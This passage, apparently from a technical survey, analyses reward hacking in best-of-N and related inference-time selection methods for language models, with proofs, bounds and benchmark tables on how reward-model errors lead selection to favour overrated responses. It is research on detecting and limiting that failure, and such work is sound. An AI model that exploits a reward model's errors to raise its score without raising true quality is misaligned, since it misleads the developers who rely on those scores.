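For example, suppose one response in a billion scores 1 and all others score 0. With this β, the KL-penalized policy returns the rare response more than 99.9 percent of the time. An algorithm sampling from the base policy would need around a billion draws to find it. The χ²-penalized policy returns it only about 29 times in a billion.

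### Choosing β without seeing the true reward

The best β is √(ε²/C), and the designer usually knows neither quantity for the prompt at hand. An error in β does not ruin the guarantee, however. If β is k times its best value, the bound becomes

regret ≤ √(C·ε²) · ( 1 + k/2 + 1/(2k) )

Setting β ten times too large or too small roughly triples the bound. A designer who knows ε but not C can set β = ε. For C = 25 and ε = 0.01, this gives a bound of 0.18 instead of 0.10.

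Huang and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty but argue that the method still improves on best-of-N, which cannot match the barrier in every case even if the designer knows C and ε. They also see an advantage in separating β from N, because the designer can make N as large as the budget allows and tune only β. In their experiments, accuracy declined less than with best-of-N across a fairly wide range of β, though avoiding the decline entirely usually required tuning β.

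Tuning β requires some information about the true reward, such as similar questions with known answers. A single β chosen this way may suit the average question but be wrong for an unusual one. Huang, Zhan and colleagues say that, for the training version, it is unclear how to choose the ideal β from data, because the ideal value depends on coverage and the true reward.

### Results on questions with known answers

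Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K, 512 problems from MATH, and the college maths and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used the same reward models and pools of answers as in their tests of best-of-N. They set N to 2¹³ (8,192) for both methods and reported InferenceTimePessimism's results at its best β. For rejection sampling, they reused the first batch of answers instead of drawing a second.

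These are the changes in accuracy relative to a single random answer when the base policy was Mistral-7B, with InferenceTimePessimism first and best-of-N second:

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +4.2% / −12.1% | +1.3% / −1.7% | +10.3% / −20.1% |
| GEMMA-RM | +25.4% / +22.5% | +14.6% / +12.7% | +46.2% / +47.5% |
| LLAMA-RM | +57.3% / +58.3% | +35.0% / +37.4% | +129.6% / +133.1% |
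| ARMO-RM | +53.2% / +63.7% | +24.6% / +22.2% | +91.4% / +102.1% |

Pessimism helped most with OASST, the weakest reward model, where it turned large losses into small gains. With ARMO-RM on GSM8K, best-of-N did clearly better than pessimism (63.7 percent versus 53.2 percent). The reported uncertainty is about 2 points for each GSM8K figure and roughly 7 to 12 points for MMLU and MATH, so many of the other differences could be due to chance.

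The other three base policies in the comparison show a similar pattern. Across all four, InferenceTimePessimism had the higher average in 28 of the 44 combinations of policy, task and reward model, best-of-N had the higher average in 15, and one was a tie. InferenceTimePessimism was ahead in 20 of the 22 combinations with the two smaller reward models, OASST and GEMMA-RM, but best-of-N was ahead in 14 of the 22 with the two larger ones.

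The comparison favours InferenceTimePessimism in one respect, because the researchers tuned β but fixed N at 8,192. They report that the two methods perform similarly when they also tune N. A preliminary test on open-ended requests, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, was too noisy to distinguish them.

Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for best-of-N's strong results. First, the answers in all three tasks are either right or wrong, and in this favourable case best-of-N with a suitable N is already close to the barrier. Second, they suggest that InferenceTimePessimism is too cautious when the reward model already underrates responses or separates right from wrong answers well. Their evidence that ARMO-RM separates answers well comes from the single GSM8K problem described earlier, with answers from Gemma-2-2B, so it does not establish why best-of-N won with Mistral-7B. A smaller β might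 also have narrowed the gap, because InferenceTimePessimism becomes as greedy as best-of-N as β approaches 0.

The base policies date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most about 7 billion parameters. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) is a newer comparison, but it uses three of the same base policies and the same four reward models on these tasks. In its experiments, with N up to 1,024, InferenceTimePessimism avoided reward hacking but stopped improving early, so it missed gains when the reward model was reliable.

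Some levelling off is inherent in the method because π_β does not change with N. But Hsu and colleagues' formula for InferenceTimePessimism makes the weight proportional to the score without first subtracting the threshold. This omission changes the selection because the weights are linear, whereas subtracting a threshold from exponential weights' scores would only rescale every weight by the same factor. In the three-response example, the overrated response has 1.7 times the weight of the good one with the threshold and 1.05 times without it. More importantly, a response that scored 0.5 would have no weight with the threshold but about half the weight of the good response without it. If the experiments used the printed formula, the early plateau may partly result from this omission.

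Best-of-Tails chooses a penalty between KL and χ² for each prompt, based on the highest scores in the batch. It moves towards χ² when many responses score close to the maximum, and towards KL when few do. In the paper's experiments, it often reached higher accuracy than InferenceTimePessimism without declining as best-of-N did. With Mistral-7B and GEMMA-RM on MATH, for example, it outperformed all the other methods tested.

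However, a rare high score may belong to an exceptional proof or an overrated one, and the pattern of scores cannot show which. If only the mean-squared error is known, rare high scores are also the least trustworthy, yet Best-of-Tails becomes less cautious in those cases. Its success therefore depends on how real reward models tend to err.

### Detecting unfamiliar responses

InferenceTimePessimism gives two responses with the same score the same weight, even if one looks normal and the other is bizarre. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead estimates whether the reward model can judge each response reliably. It adapts a technique that rewards reinforcement learning agents for exploring unfamiliar situations, and uses it to penalize unfamiliar responses.

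The method trains a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of a response. The training set consists of ordinary responses from the base policy and needs no labels for quality. The predictor should be accurate on responses like these and less accurate on unusual ones. Its squared error, u(x, y), therefore serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The method then draws N responses and returns the one with the highest value of

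r̂(x, y) − k·u(x, y)

where k sets the strength of the penalty. In the three-response example, suppose the predictor's penalty is at least 0.06 larger for the overrated response than for the good one. The good response then has the higher adjusted score, and the method returns it almost always once N is large. If both responses look equally familiar, the method behaves like best-of-N, and its average true reward falls to 0.50.

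The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base policy and OASST as the reward model, with N up to 512. The researchers trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K questions, but also tested it on MATH-500, which has harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. The table gives the highest accuracy across all values of N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

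| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only (best-of-N) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. On the other two tasks, ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the most familiar response gave the best results, but a designer without an answer key might not have known to discard the score.

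Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model gave a high score to a long, wrong answer that did not follow the required format. The penalty moved that answer from first place to 996th out of 1,000 and favoured a short, correct answer in the right format. Penalising unfamiliar answers is useful when typical answers are well formatted and often right, but it would also count against an unusual, correct proof.

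Accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was 81.0 percent when the predictor had to reproduce the reward model's representation, but at most 74.9 percent when it had to reproduce the output of a random network. A larger predictor fitted the representation more closely but gave slightly worse results. The researchers suggest that it could also reproduce unusual responses, and so could not distinguish them from typical ones.

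*From Curiosity to Caution* describes InferenceTimePessimism as overly conservative, but its main experiments compare the new method with best-of-N, not with InferenceTimePessimism. The paper proves that, in a simplified case with linear rewards, its method outperforms best-of-N by an amount that grows at least as fast as √(log N).

The guarantee does not contradict the barrier, because it assumes that the reward model's serious errors fall on responses unfamiliar to the predictor, and the barrier's setting does not include this assumption. In the two-group example, letters about withholding rent and letters about deducting repair costs could both be fully familiar to the predictor. It would then give them the same penalty, and the designer would still not know which group is lawful.

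## How the distribution of the error changes the limit

The barrier assumes only a bound on the reward model's mean-squared error, which can be the same whether the model makes small errors on every response or large errors on a few. A designer who also knows how often large errors occur can sometimes guarantee much more true reward.

### Errors that are almost never large

Let z(y) = r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y) be the signed error on a response, and z̄ its average over the base policy's responses. The error is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter σ if

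log E_{π_ref} [ exp( t·(z(y) − z̄) ) ] ≤ t²σ²/2 for every number t

A bell curve with standard deviation σ satisfies this condition with equality. The condition makes large errors exponentially rare, because the chance that z exceeds its average by a or more is at most exp(−a²/(2σ²)). With σ = 0.05, fewer than one response in 10²¹ can have an error at least 0.5 above the average, whereas a mean-squared error of 0.05² alone allows as many as one in 100.

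The matching measure of how far a policy departs from the base policy is the KL divergence, the average of log w(y) over the responses that the policy returns. For any function h, Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms) gives

log E_{π_ref} [ exp(h) ] ≥ log E_π [ exp(h)/w ] ≥ E_π [ h ] − KL

Setting h = t·(z − z̄) with t > 0 and using the sub-Gaussian condition gives

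E_π [ z ] − z̄ ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2·KL)/σ, so

E_π [ z ] − z̄ ≤ σ·√(2·KL)

The average error therefore rises by at most σ√(2·KL). For best-of-N, the KL divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N. The table compares the resulting limit with the earlier one, √(N·ε²), for σ = ε = 0.05.

| N | Limit from mean-squared error | Limit from sub-Gaussian error |
|---|---|---|
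| 10 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 1.58 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 0.25 |

When scores range from 0 to 1, the first limit is useless at N = 1,000, but the second still guarantees most of the score.

However, nobody can check σ by sampling. Suppose the reward model overrates one response in a billion by 0.5. This adds almost nothing to ε², but a policy that always returned that response would have a KL divergence of log(10⁹), or 20.7, so σ must be at least 0.5/√(2 × 20.7), or 0.078. In the three-response example, ε is 0.05 but σ is at least 0.16. Any error between −1 and 1 is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, so the condition is informative only when σ is small.

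### The KL divergence of best-of-N

Many papers, including the OpenAI study of overoptimization, treated log N − (N − 1)/N as the exact KL divergence of best-of-N. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula is only an upper bound. In the paper's example, a model has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-N returns the worse one with probability 1/2^N, so its KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, whereas the formula gives 5.9 at N = 1,000.

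The formula fails here because the same response appears many times in a batch. If no response has a probability above p, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)p. For N = 1,000 and p = 10⁻⁹, the error is at most 0.002, so the formula is nearly exact for long responses, which are each very improbable. The limits in the table remain valid even when the formula overstates the divergence, since they require only an upper bound on it.

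Beirami and colleagues assumed that no two responses have the same score. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved the bound under weaker conditions that allow ties. Mroueh mainly studied the reward itself, and showed that the limit of σ·√(2·KL) on the gain in average reward, described earlier for rewards that follow a bell curve, holds whenever rewards are sub-Gaussian under the base policy. At a given KL divergence, no algorithm can exceed this limit unless rewards under the base policy have a heavier upper tail, which makes exceptional responses less rare. For a class of tails between the bell curve and the exponential, the limit gains a term proportional to the KL divergence.

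Mroueh also offers an explanation for the fall in true reward under heavy optimization. Subtracting a term proportional to a KL divergence gives a limit that resembles the rise-and-fall curve from OpenAI's experiments. But the derivation assumes that overrating grows at least in proportion to that divergence, so it shows how growing overrating lowers the limit but not why overrating would grow this way.

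### A lower barrier in the two-group example

The sub-Gaussian condition also limits what an unlucky world can do to the designer. In the two-group example, with C = 100 and ε = 0.05, the lawful letters could be underrated by as much as δ = 0.354. A policy that returns only the lawful group has a KL divergence of log 100, and the average error under it differs from the base policy's by δ. With σ = 0.05,

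δ ≤ 0.05 · √(2·log 100) ≈ 0.152

A direct calculation from the definition gives the same maximum to three decimal places, so the example can reach this value. The rest of the argument is unchanged, so every method still has a regret of at least 0.152 in one of the two worlds, however many letters it draws. This lower bound is less than half the one from mean-squared error alone, and it grows with √(log C) instead of √C. For C = 10,000, the maximum δ is 0.21, while mean-squared error alone would allow 0.5.

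Best-of-N also gets a useful guarantee. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1 and the comparator makes no response more than 100 times as likely as the base policy does. With 1,000 draws, the comparator's average score exceeds that of best-of-N by at most 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. Overrated selections can add at most 0.172 to the regret and underrated comparator responses at most 0.152, so the regret is at most about 0.32. Mean-squared error alone gives no guarantee in this case.

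### Errors with a heavy tail

The error can instead be *heavy-tailed*, meaning that its extreme values are not exponentially rare. Formally, a distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0, the chance of exceeding x multiplied by exp(t·x) grows without limit as x increases. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if scores under the base policy are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

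The construction slightly raises the probability of extreme scores. For example, suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, so errors above 10,000 have a probability of 10⁻¹². A policy that returns responses with errors this large one time in 1,000 raises the average error by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.02. If the error were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, 0.87, the same divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.17. If the threshold is a million instead of 10,000, and the policy returns responses above it one time in 100,000, the average error still rises by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.0003.

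The policy behaves like the base policy almost all the time, so its average true reward barely changes if true rewards are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call it "catastrophic Goodhart" when the score grows without limit but the true reward doesn't improve. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theory here doesn't assume that the error is independent of the true reward. It shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training or selection will find them.

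A second result is closer to best-of-N because it considers responses that score above a threshold. It assumes that the true reward and the error are independent. If the error has a slightly stronger form of heavy tail, and the true reward has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail, then the average true reward of the responses above the threshold approaches the base policy's average as the threshold rises. If the error instead has a very light tail and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward of these responses grows without limit.

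Gui and colleagues derive a version for bounded true rewards that shows why the tail of the error distribution matters. Suppose right answers score 1 plus an error, wrong answers score 0 plus an error, and half of all answers are right. A right answer scores s when its error is s − 1, and a wrong answer scores s when its error is s. The odds that an answer with score s is right are therefore p(s − 1)/p(s), where p is the probability density of the error.

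| Error | Odds that an answer scoring s is right | Accuracy of best-of-N as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation σ | exp((2s − 1)/(2σ²)), which grows without limit | Rises towards 100% |
| Laplace (exponential tails), scale 1 | e ≈ 2.7 for every s ≥ 1 | Levels off at 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.5 at s = 10 and 1.04 at s = 100 | Peaks at N = 11, then returns towards 50% |

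When the error has a heavy tail, an extremely high score is almost no evidence that an answer is right, because a huge error could produce that score about as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one. True reward can fall back to 50 percent very slowly as the number of draws grows. In simulations with up to 512 draws, it clearly fell when the error distribution had 6 or fewer degrees of freedom but kept rising with 30, although the theory predicts that it eventually falls in that case too.

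In the barrier setting, true rewards have a known range, so a designer can avoid unlimited scores by clipping the scores to that range. Clipping never increases the error. In the last row of the table, all answers scoring above 1 would then tie, so best-of-N would choose among them at random. Its accuracy would settle at 72 percent instead of returning to 50 percent. Clipping is less attractive when the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program, which would lose its incentive to account for huge gains and losses.

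### Tails in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. If a policy returned the highest-scoring sequence they found in 1 percent of its responses, its average score would rise by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. These results suggest light tails, but they concern the scores rather than the errors, and neither test could cover all possible texts.

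Independent light-tailed errors cannot explain the fall in true reward seen in experiments, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true reward. In their example, true rewards follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is exact, except that responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 get an additional bell-curve error with variance 4. The error averages zero at every level of true reward and is never heavy-tailed, but almost all extreme scores belong to mediocre responses. The limiting true reward is 1, the top of the noisy range, because a higher true reward makes an extreme score more likely within that range. The paper gives the limit as 0. Both values are finite, whereas with an independent light-tailed error the true reward would grow without limit.

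### An exact formula for the gain in true reward

Tail conditions give upper limits on the harm. With true rewards for a sample of the base policy's responses, a designer can estimate the gain itself. For any policy with likelihood ratio w, the average true reward is E_{π_ref}[w·r*], and w averages 1 under the base policy. Therefore

J(π; x) − J(π_ref; x) = Cov_{π_ref} ( r*, w )

where Cov is the covariance, the average product minus the product of the averages. Selection improves true reward exactly when it favours responses with above-average true reward.

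Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, apply this to the exponential tilt, for which w is exp(β·r̂) divided by its average. The formula then gives the gain in one reward from optimizing another. In the three-response example, it gives these gains over the base policy:

| β | Gain in average score | Gain in average true reward |
|---|---|---|
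| 10 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

If the same reward is optimized and measured, the gain equals (1/β) times the sum of two KL divergences, one in each direction between the tilted policy and the base policy. Unlike Mroueh's upper limit, this is an equality, and it needs no assumption about tails.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive a similar formula for the loss in true reward from using an imperfect score, in which each response's error enters through the factor exp(β·z). They conclude that the loss grows exponentially with the error and with β, but exponential growth describes the weights better than the loss. In the three-response example, the overrated response's factor at β = 100 is e⁵⁰, while the loss in true reward cannot exceed 0.5. An error that is the same for every response causes no loss.

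They also prove that averaging the scores of n independently trained reward models brings the tilted policy's true reward within order 1/√n of the value it would have if infinitely many such models were averaged. Like averaging repeated queries to one model, this removes independent errors but not shared ones, which are likely when all the models start from the same pretrained model.

In experiments on safety and summarization, best-of-N came close to the highest average score possible at each KL divergence, while three common training methods fell well short. The experiments measured the same reward that the methods optimized, so they show that best-of-N raises the score efficiently, but not how it affects true reward. Estimating the score gain typically took fewer than 1,000 base-model responses per prompt, though large β required more. Estimating the gain in true reward instead would require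 knowing the true reward of each sampled response.

### True reward at each score rank

For best-of-N, the covariance formula takes a particularly simple form. Give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base policy's responses that score below it, and let Q(u) be the average true reward at rank u. All N draws rank below u with probability u^N, so the rank of the selected response has density N·u^(N−1). Its average true reward is therefore

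V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

The curve Q alone determines the true reward of best-of-N for every N. Stretching or squeezing the score scale doesn't change Q, so it doesn't change the true reward.

In the three-response example, Q is 0 up to rank 0.495, 1 from there to 0.995, and 0.5 above that. The integral gives the formula found earlier by counting cases.

Gui and colleagues also derive the value of one more draw:

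V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N·(1 − u) dQ(u)

The factor u^N·(1 − u) is the probability that the first N draws all rank below u and the next one ranks above it. It is largest at u = N/(N + 1), so the 100th draw helps if true reward is rising with rank around the 99th percentile and hurts if it is falling there. Gui and colleagues prove that V never has more turning points than Q. So more draws never hurt if true reward always rises with score, and V has at most one peak if Q rises and then falls.

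*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* makes the stronger claim, in its first theorem, that for any bounded true reward, V either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. This is false in general. Suppose answers are wrong in the bottom half of the ranks, correct from the 50th to the 99th percentile, wrong from the 99th to the 99.99th, and correct above that. The accuracy of best-of-N is then 93 percent at N = 6, about 6 percent at N = 500 and more than 99.9 percent at N = 100,000. A designer who stops at the first peak would miss the later recovery, though few could draw enough samples to reach it.

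### Tuning selection with labelled responses

The same paper turns the rank curve into a tuning method called HedgeTune. It converts scores to ranks, estimates Q from responses with known true rewards, and finds the N at which the slope of V is zero:

∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + N·log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

In the three-response example, the solution is 8.07, which rounds to the true peak at N = 8. HedgeTune can also set β for soft best-of-N, or the average batch size for *Best-of-Poisson*, which is best-of-N with a random number of responses. Best-of-Poisson has only one parameter to tune, and when scores are spread evenly, it is within a KL divergence of 0.007 of an exponential tilt with the same average score.

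The first experiment used 60,000 responses to a single summarization prompt. It treated a reward model's scores as the true reward, then reversed the relationship between the score used for selection and the true reward among the highest-scoring responses. Even when this affected only the top 5 percent, soft best-of-N with a tuned β achieved about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-N once N reached about 50. The second experiment trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. A larger reward model, AlpacaRM, supplied the true reward. Where true reward rose and then fell as N grew, tuning N found the peak, and tuning β kept soft best-of-N at its best value as N increased further. Where the score consistently conflicted with the true reward, returning a random response worked best.

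HedgeTune needs true rewards only once, for calibration, but the experiments used a large number of them. The second experiment used 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, or about 10 million responses with known true rewards. Labeling that many responses is feasible for another model but not for human judges.

Gui and colleagues use fewer labels to answer a simpler question, whether it is safe to use the full batch. Their audit compares the accuracy of the highest-scoring responses with the average accuracy. If the top responses are less accurate than average, the audit limits N to the value that worked best on the labelled data. They tested it on 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 labelled responses per prompt from four base policies. They used half of the data to set the limit and the other half to test it, then swapped the halves.

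The audit raised an alarm for six of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, all on a set of Python programming problems. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at N = 32. With three others, selection lowered accuracy from the second draw onwards, with falls of between 7.6 and 17.1 points. In the six combinations, the limit on N improved accuracy by an average of 9.2 points over best-of-32, as did a tuned, rank-based form of soft best-of-N. Across all 65, the limit improved accuracy by only 0.85 points, because most combinations had no problem to fix.

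The audit, which checks only the top scores, was little better than ordinary ranking accuracy at predicting where a limit would help. Ranking accuracy measures how often a right answer outscores a wrong one. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the audit's measure scored 0.983 and ranking accuracy scored 0.972, a difference within the margin of error. Unlike ranking accuracy, the audit also shows which values of N are at risk.

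When Gui and colleagues withheld the questions on MATH-500, accuracy peaked at N = 4 instead of N = 64, and at N = 256 it was 6.0 points below the peak. But when they kept the usual chat format and replaced each question with a placeholder, the top 1 percent of answers were again better than average, and accuracy showed no clear fall. The change of format in the first test may therefore have caused much of the failure.

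No labelled pool can show that best-of-N is safe at larger N. A reward model fault that affects only the top-scoring 0.01% of responses can change the accuracy of best-of-N by at most 0.3 percentage points at N = 32, but by up to 63 points at N = 10,000.

### Adapting to the scores alone

Best-of-Tails chooses a penalty between KL and χ² for each prompt and needs no true rewards to select a response. Hsu and colleagues assume that the share of responses scoring within g of the maximum score, 1, is about g^(1/κ). With κ = 2, 10 percent of responses score above 0.99, and with κ = 0.5, only 0.01 percent do. They call the first pattern heavy-tailed, but the term here describes how many scores are close to the maximum and is unrelated to the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues study.

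The method estimates κ from the highest K scores in the batch, where K is about √N:

κ̂ = (1/K) · Σᵢ log( (1 − r₍K+1₎) / (1 − r₍ᵢ₎) )

Here r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th highest score, and the sum runs from 1 to K. It then sets a number a = 1 + κ̂/(κ̂ + κ₀), where κ₀ is typically the median κ̂ across prompts, and gives each response the weight

( 1 + (a − 1)·r̂/λ )^(1/(a−1))

where λ is the strength of the penalty. As a approaches 1, the weight becomes exponential in the score, as under a KL penalty, and at a = 2 it is linear. With λ = 0.1, a response that scores 1 gets 148 times the weight of one that scores 0.5 when a is close to 1, 2.9 times when a is 1.5, and 1.8 times when a is 2.

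Besides maths and multiple-choice questions, Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on open-ended requests from AlpacaFarm, using one reward model for selection and another as the true reward. Best-of-N and soft best-of-N eventually lost true reward as N grew, and pessimistic selection levelled off early, while Best-of-Tails kept its true reward high up to the largest batches. They warn that the estimate of κ is noisy below about 50 draws and can be misleading when the scores form several clusters. The parameters λ and κ₀ also need validation, so a designer would still want some labelled prompts before relying on the method.

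In their audit, Gui and colleagues tested whether the spread of the top scores, measured without labels, could predict where a limit on N would help. This measure scored 0.355, which is worse than chance. They could not test Best-of-Tails on the same data, and its estimate of κ may be more informative than the measure they tested.

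## Judging responses by rankings instead of squared error

Most of the guarantees so far measure both the reward model's error and a method's success on a numerical scale. But developers usually train reward models on comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two responses. Benchmarks for chat models also report how often a judge prefers a model's response to a baseline's. Sriraman and Block argue that squared error and expected reward are the wrong measures in this setting, and that best-of-N looks suboptimal mainly because the theory uses them.

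### Errors that leave the ranking unchanged

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score or adding the same constant to each does not change its choice. Either change can greatly increase the squared error, as the four letters to the landlord show.

| Letter | True reward | Score | Score doubled | Score plus 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
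| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Mean-squared error | | 0.04 | 0.696 | 0.19 |

With any of these three sets of scores, best-of-4 returns letter D 34 percent of the time.

Part of the squared error is therefore harmless to best-of-N. Let z be the signed error on a response and z̄ its average under the base policy. Then

ε² = z̄² + E_{π_ref} [ (z − z̄)² ]

For the original scores, this is 0.04 = 0.01 + 0.03. The 0.01 is harmless because subtracting z̄ from every score would remove it without changing the ranking.

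Stretching or squeezing the scale can remove more of the error. The harmless part of the error is everything that a strictly increasing transformation of the scores could remove. Here the reward model ranks D above B and C. The best transformation keeps that order but moves the three scores very close to 0.667, the average true reward of B, C and D, and moves A's score to 0.5. This lowers the mean-squared error to about 0.017, the limit for any such transformation, so about 57 percent of the original error was harmless. A designer cannot calculate this share without the true rewards.

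Multiplying the scores by a positive constant leaves selection unchanged only for methods that use ranks alone, although Sriraman and Block write that this is true of every selection algorithm. In χ²-penalized selection, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, while adding a constant to every score only moves the threshold.

### Pairwise error and win rate

Sriraman and Block replace both measures with ones based on comparisons. For any reward function r, let

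φ_r(y, y′) = 1 if r(y) > r(y′), ½ if r(y) = r(y′), and 0 if r(y) < r(y′)

The *pairwise error* is the average disagreement between the reward model and the true reward about two independent responses from the base policy:

ε_pw = E_{y, y′ ∼ π_ref} [ |φ_r̂(y, y′) − φ_r*(y, y′)| ]

The *win rate* of a policy π is the chance that its response beats a random response from the base policy, with ties counting half:

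R(π) = E_{y ∼ π, y′ ∼ π_ref} [ φ_r*(y, y′) ]

The base policy has a win rate of ½ by symmetry. Regret now means the comparator's win rate minus the method's.

The reward model is wrong only about pairs of D and another letter, so ε_pw is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 for all three sets of scores in the table. Developers already test reward models with a similar measure. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines accuracy as the share of unseen comparisons in which the preferred response scores higher, counting ties as half. If the comparisons are between responses from the base policy and the true rewards have no ties, the pairwise error is 1 minus this accuracy.

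Letters A, B, C and D have win rates of 0.30, 0.65, 0.90 and 0.05. Best-of-4 has a win rate of 0.54, so it beats a single random letter, although its average true reward is slightly lower than that letter's. Letter D loses almost every comparison, but each loss counts the same however bad the letter is.

Pairwise error is still an average over the base policy, so it does not show where the errors fall. Suppose the reward model ranked D last, as it should, but swapped A and B. The pairwise error would rise from 0.18 to 0.24, yet for large N, best-of-N would almost always return the best letter, C, whereas with the original reward model it returns D. Only a pairwise error of zero rules out this problem. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is optimal for best-of-N at any N, although it can be worse than a less accurate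 one for reinforcement learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) similarly criticizes ranking accuracy for treating all misrankings as equally harmful, and notes that it often correlates poorly with a language model's performance after training.

### Measuring coverage with a cap

In place of the coverage coefficient C, which goes with squared error, Sriraman and Block use the *E_M divergence*. It measures how much of the comparator's probability lies above a cap M on the likelihood ratio w*(y) = π*(y)/π_ref(y):

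E_M(π* ‖ π_ref) = E_{y ∼ π_ref} [ max(w*(y) − M, 0) ]

The divergence E_M is the smallest share of the comparator's probability that must move to other responses so that no response is more than M times as likely as under the base policy. In the earlier example of numbered responses, where C is 4.3 and C∞ is 1,024, E_M is 2.3 percent when M is 10 and 0.24 percent when M is 100. E_M is zero when M reaches C∞.

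A small coverage coefficient guarantees a small E_M. Since (w − 2M)² is never negative, w − M is at most w²/(4M), and averaging over the base policy gives

E_M(π* ‖ π_ref) ≤ C/(4M)

The divergence also gives a lower bound on the number of samples a method needs. To imitate a comparator to within a tolerance of δ, it needs at least M samples, where M is the smallest value for which E_M is at most δ.

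### The guarantee for best-of-N

The key step is to bound how much a policy's win rate can change when the true reward replaces the reward model as the judge. If the policy makes no response more than M times as likely as the base policy does, each disagreement between the two judges occurs at most M times as often as under the base policy, so the win rate changes by at most M·ε_pw. For best-of-N, the limit is N·ε_pw.

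The rest of the argument follows the earlier proof for expected reward, with a cap of M on the comparator's ratios. It gives, for any M,

regret ≤ E_M(π* ‖ π_ref) + (M + N)·ε_pw + ½·exp(−N/M)

For example, suppose ε_pw is 0.001 and the comparator makes no response more than 25 times as likely, so that E_25 = 0. With M = 25, the limit is 0.23 at N = 25 and falls to its minimum of 0.125 at about N = 75. At N = 1,000 it exceeds 1, so it no longer guarantees anything.

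Setting M = N/log(1/ε_pw) gives their Theorem 3:

regret ≲ N·ε_pw·log(1/ε_pw) + E_M(π* ‖ π_ref)

If we know only C, we can replace E_M with C/(4M) and tune N to get a regret of order √(C·ε_pw), up to a logarithmic factor. This resembles the barrier √(C·ε²), with the pairwise error ε_pw in place of the mean-squared error ε².

Theorem 4 shows that no other method can do much better in the worst case. Its proof gives every response the same score. Under any method, responses with at least half of the base policy's total probability become at most twice as likely. From these, the proof picks a group with base probability ε_pw and makes only that group good. The method returns a response from this group with probability at most 2·ε_pw, while a comparator that makes the group M* times as likely does so with probability M*·ε_pw. The regret in win rate is half the difference, which is at least (M*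 − 2)·ε_pw/2.

For M* = 25 and ε_pw = 0.001, this lower bound is 0.0115, about a tenth of the upper limit of 0.125. Best-of-N is "optimal" only up to constant and logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that each individual response has probability zero, which is roughly true of long responses. It uses only true rewards of 0 or 1, so it doesn't need the enormous rewards used in the proof of Huang and colleagues.

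The number of draws is also near the minimum. Proposition 1 gives a case in which every method has regret of at least ½·(1 − 1/M)^N, even with a perfect reward model. With M = 25, getting regret below 0.01 takes at least 96 draws.

### Removing reward hacking

Reward hacking still occurs when N is too large. In the three-response example, the reward model misjudges only pairs in which one response is good and the other is overrated, so the pairwise error is 0.005. The win rate of best-of-N rises to 74 percent at N = 8 and then falls to 50 percent at N = 1,000, which is no better than a random draw.

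Sriraman and Block's variant of best-of-N limits how far selection can favour any response, however large N is. It aims for the policy that maximizes

E_{y ∼ π} [ r̂(y) ] − R_max · E_M(π ‖ π_ref)

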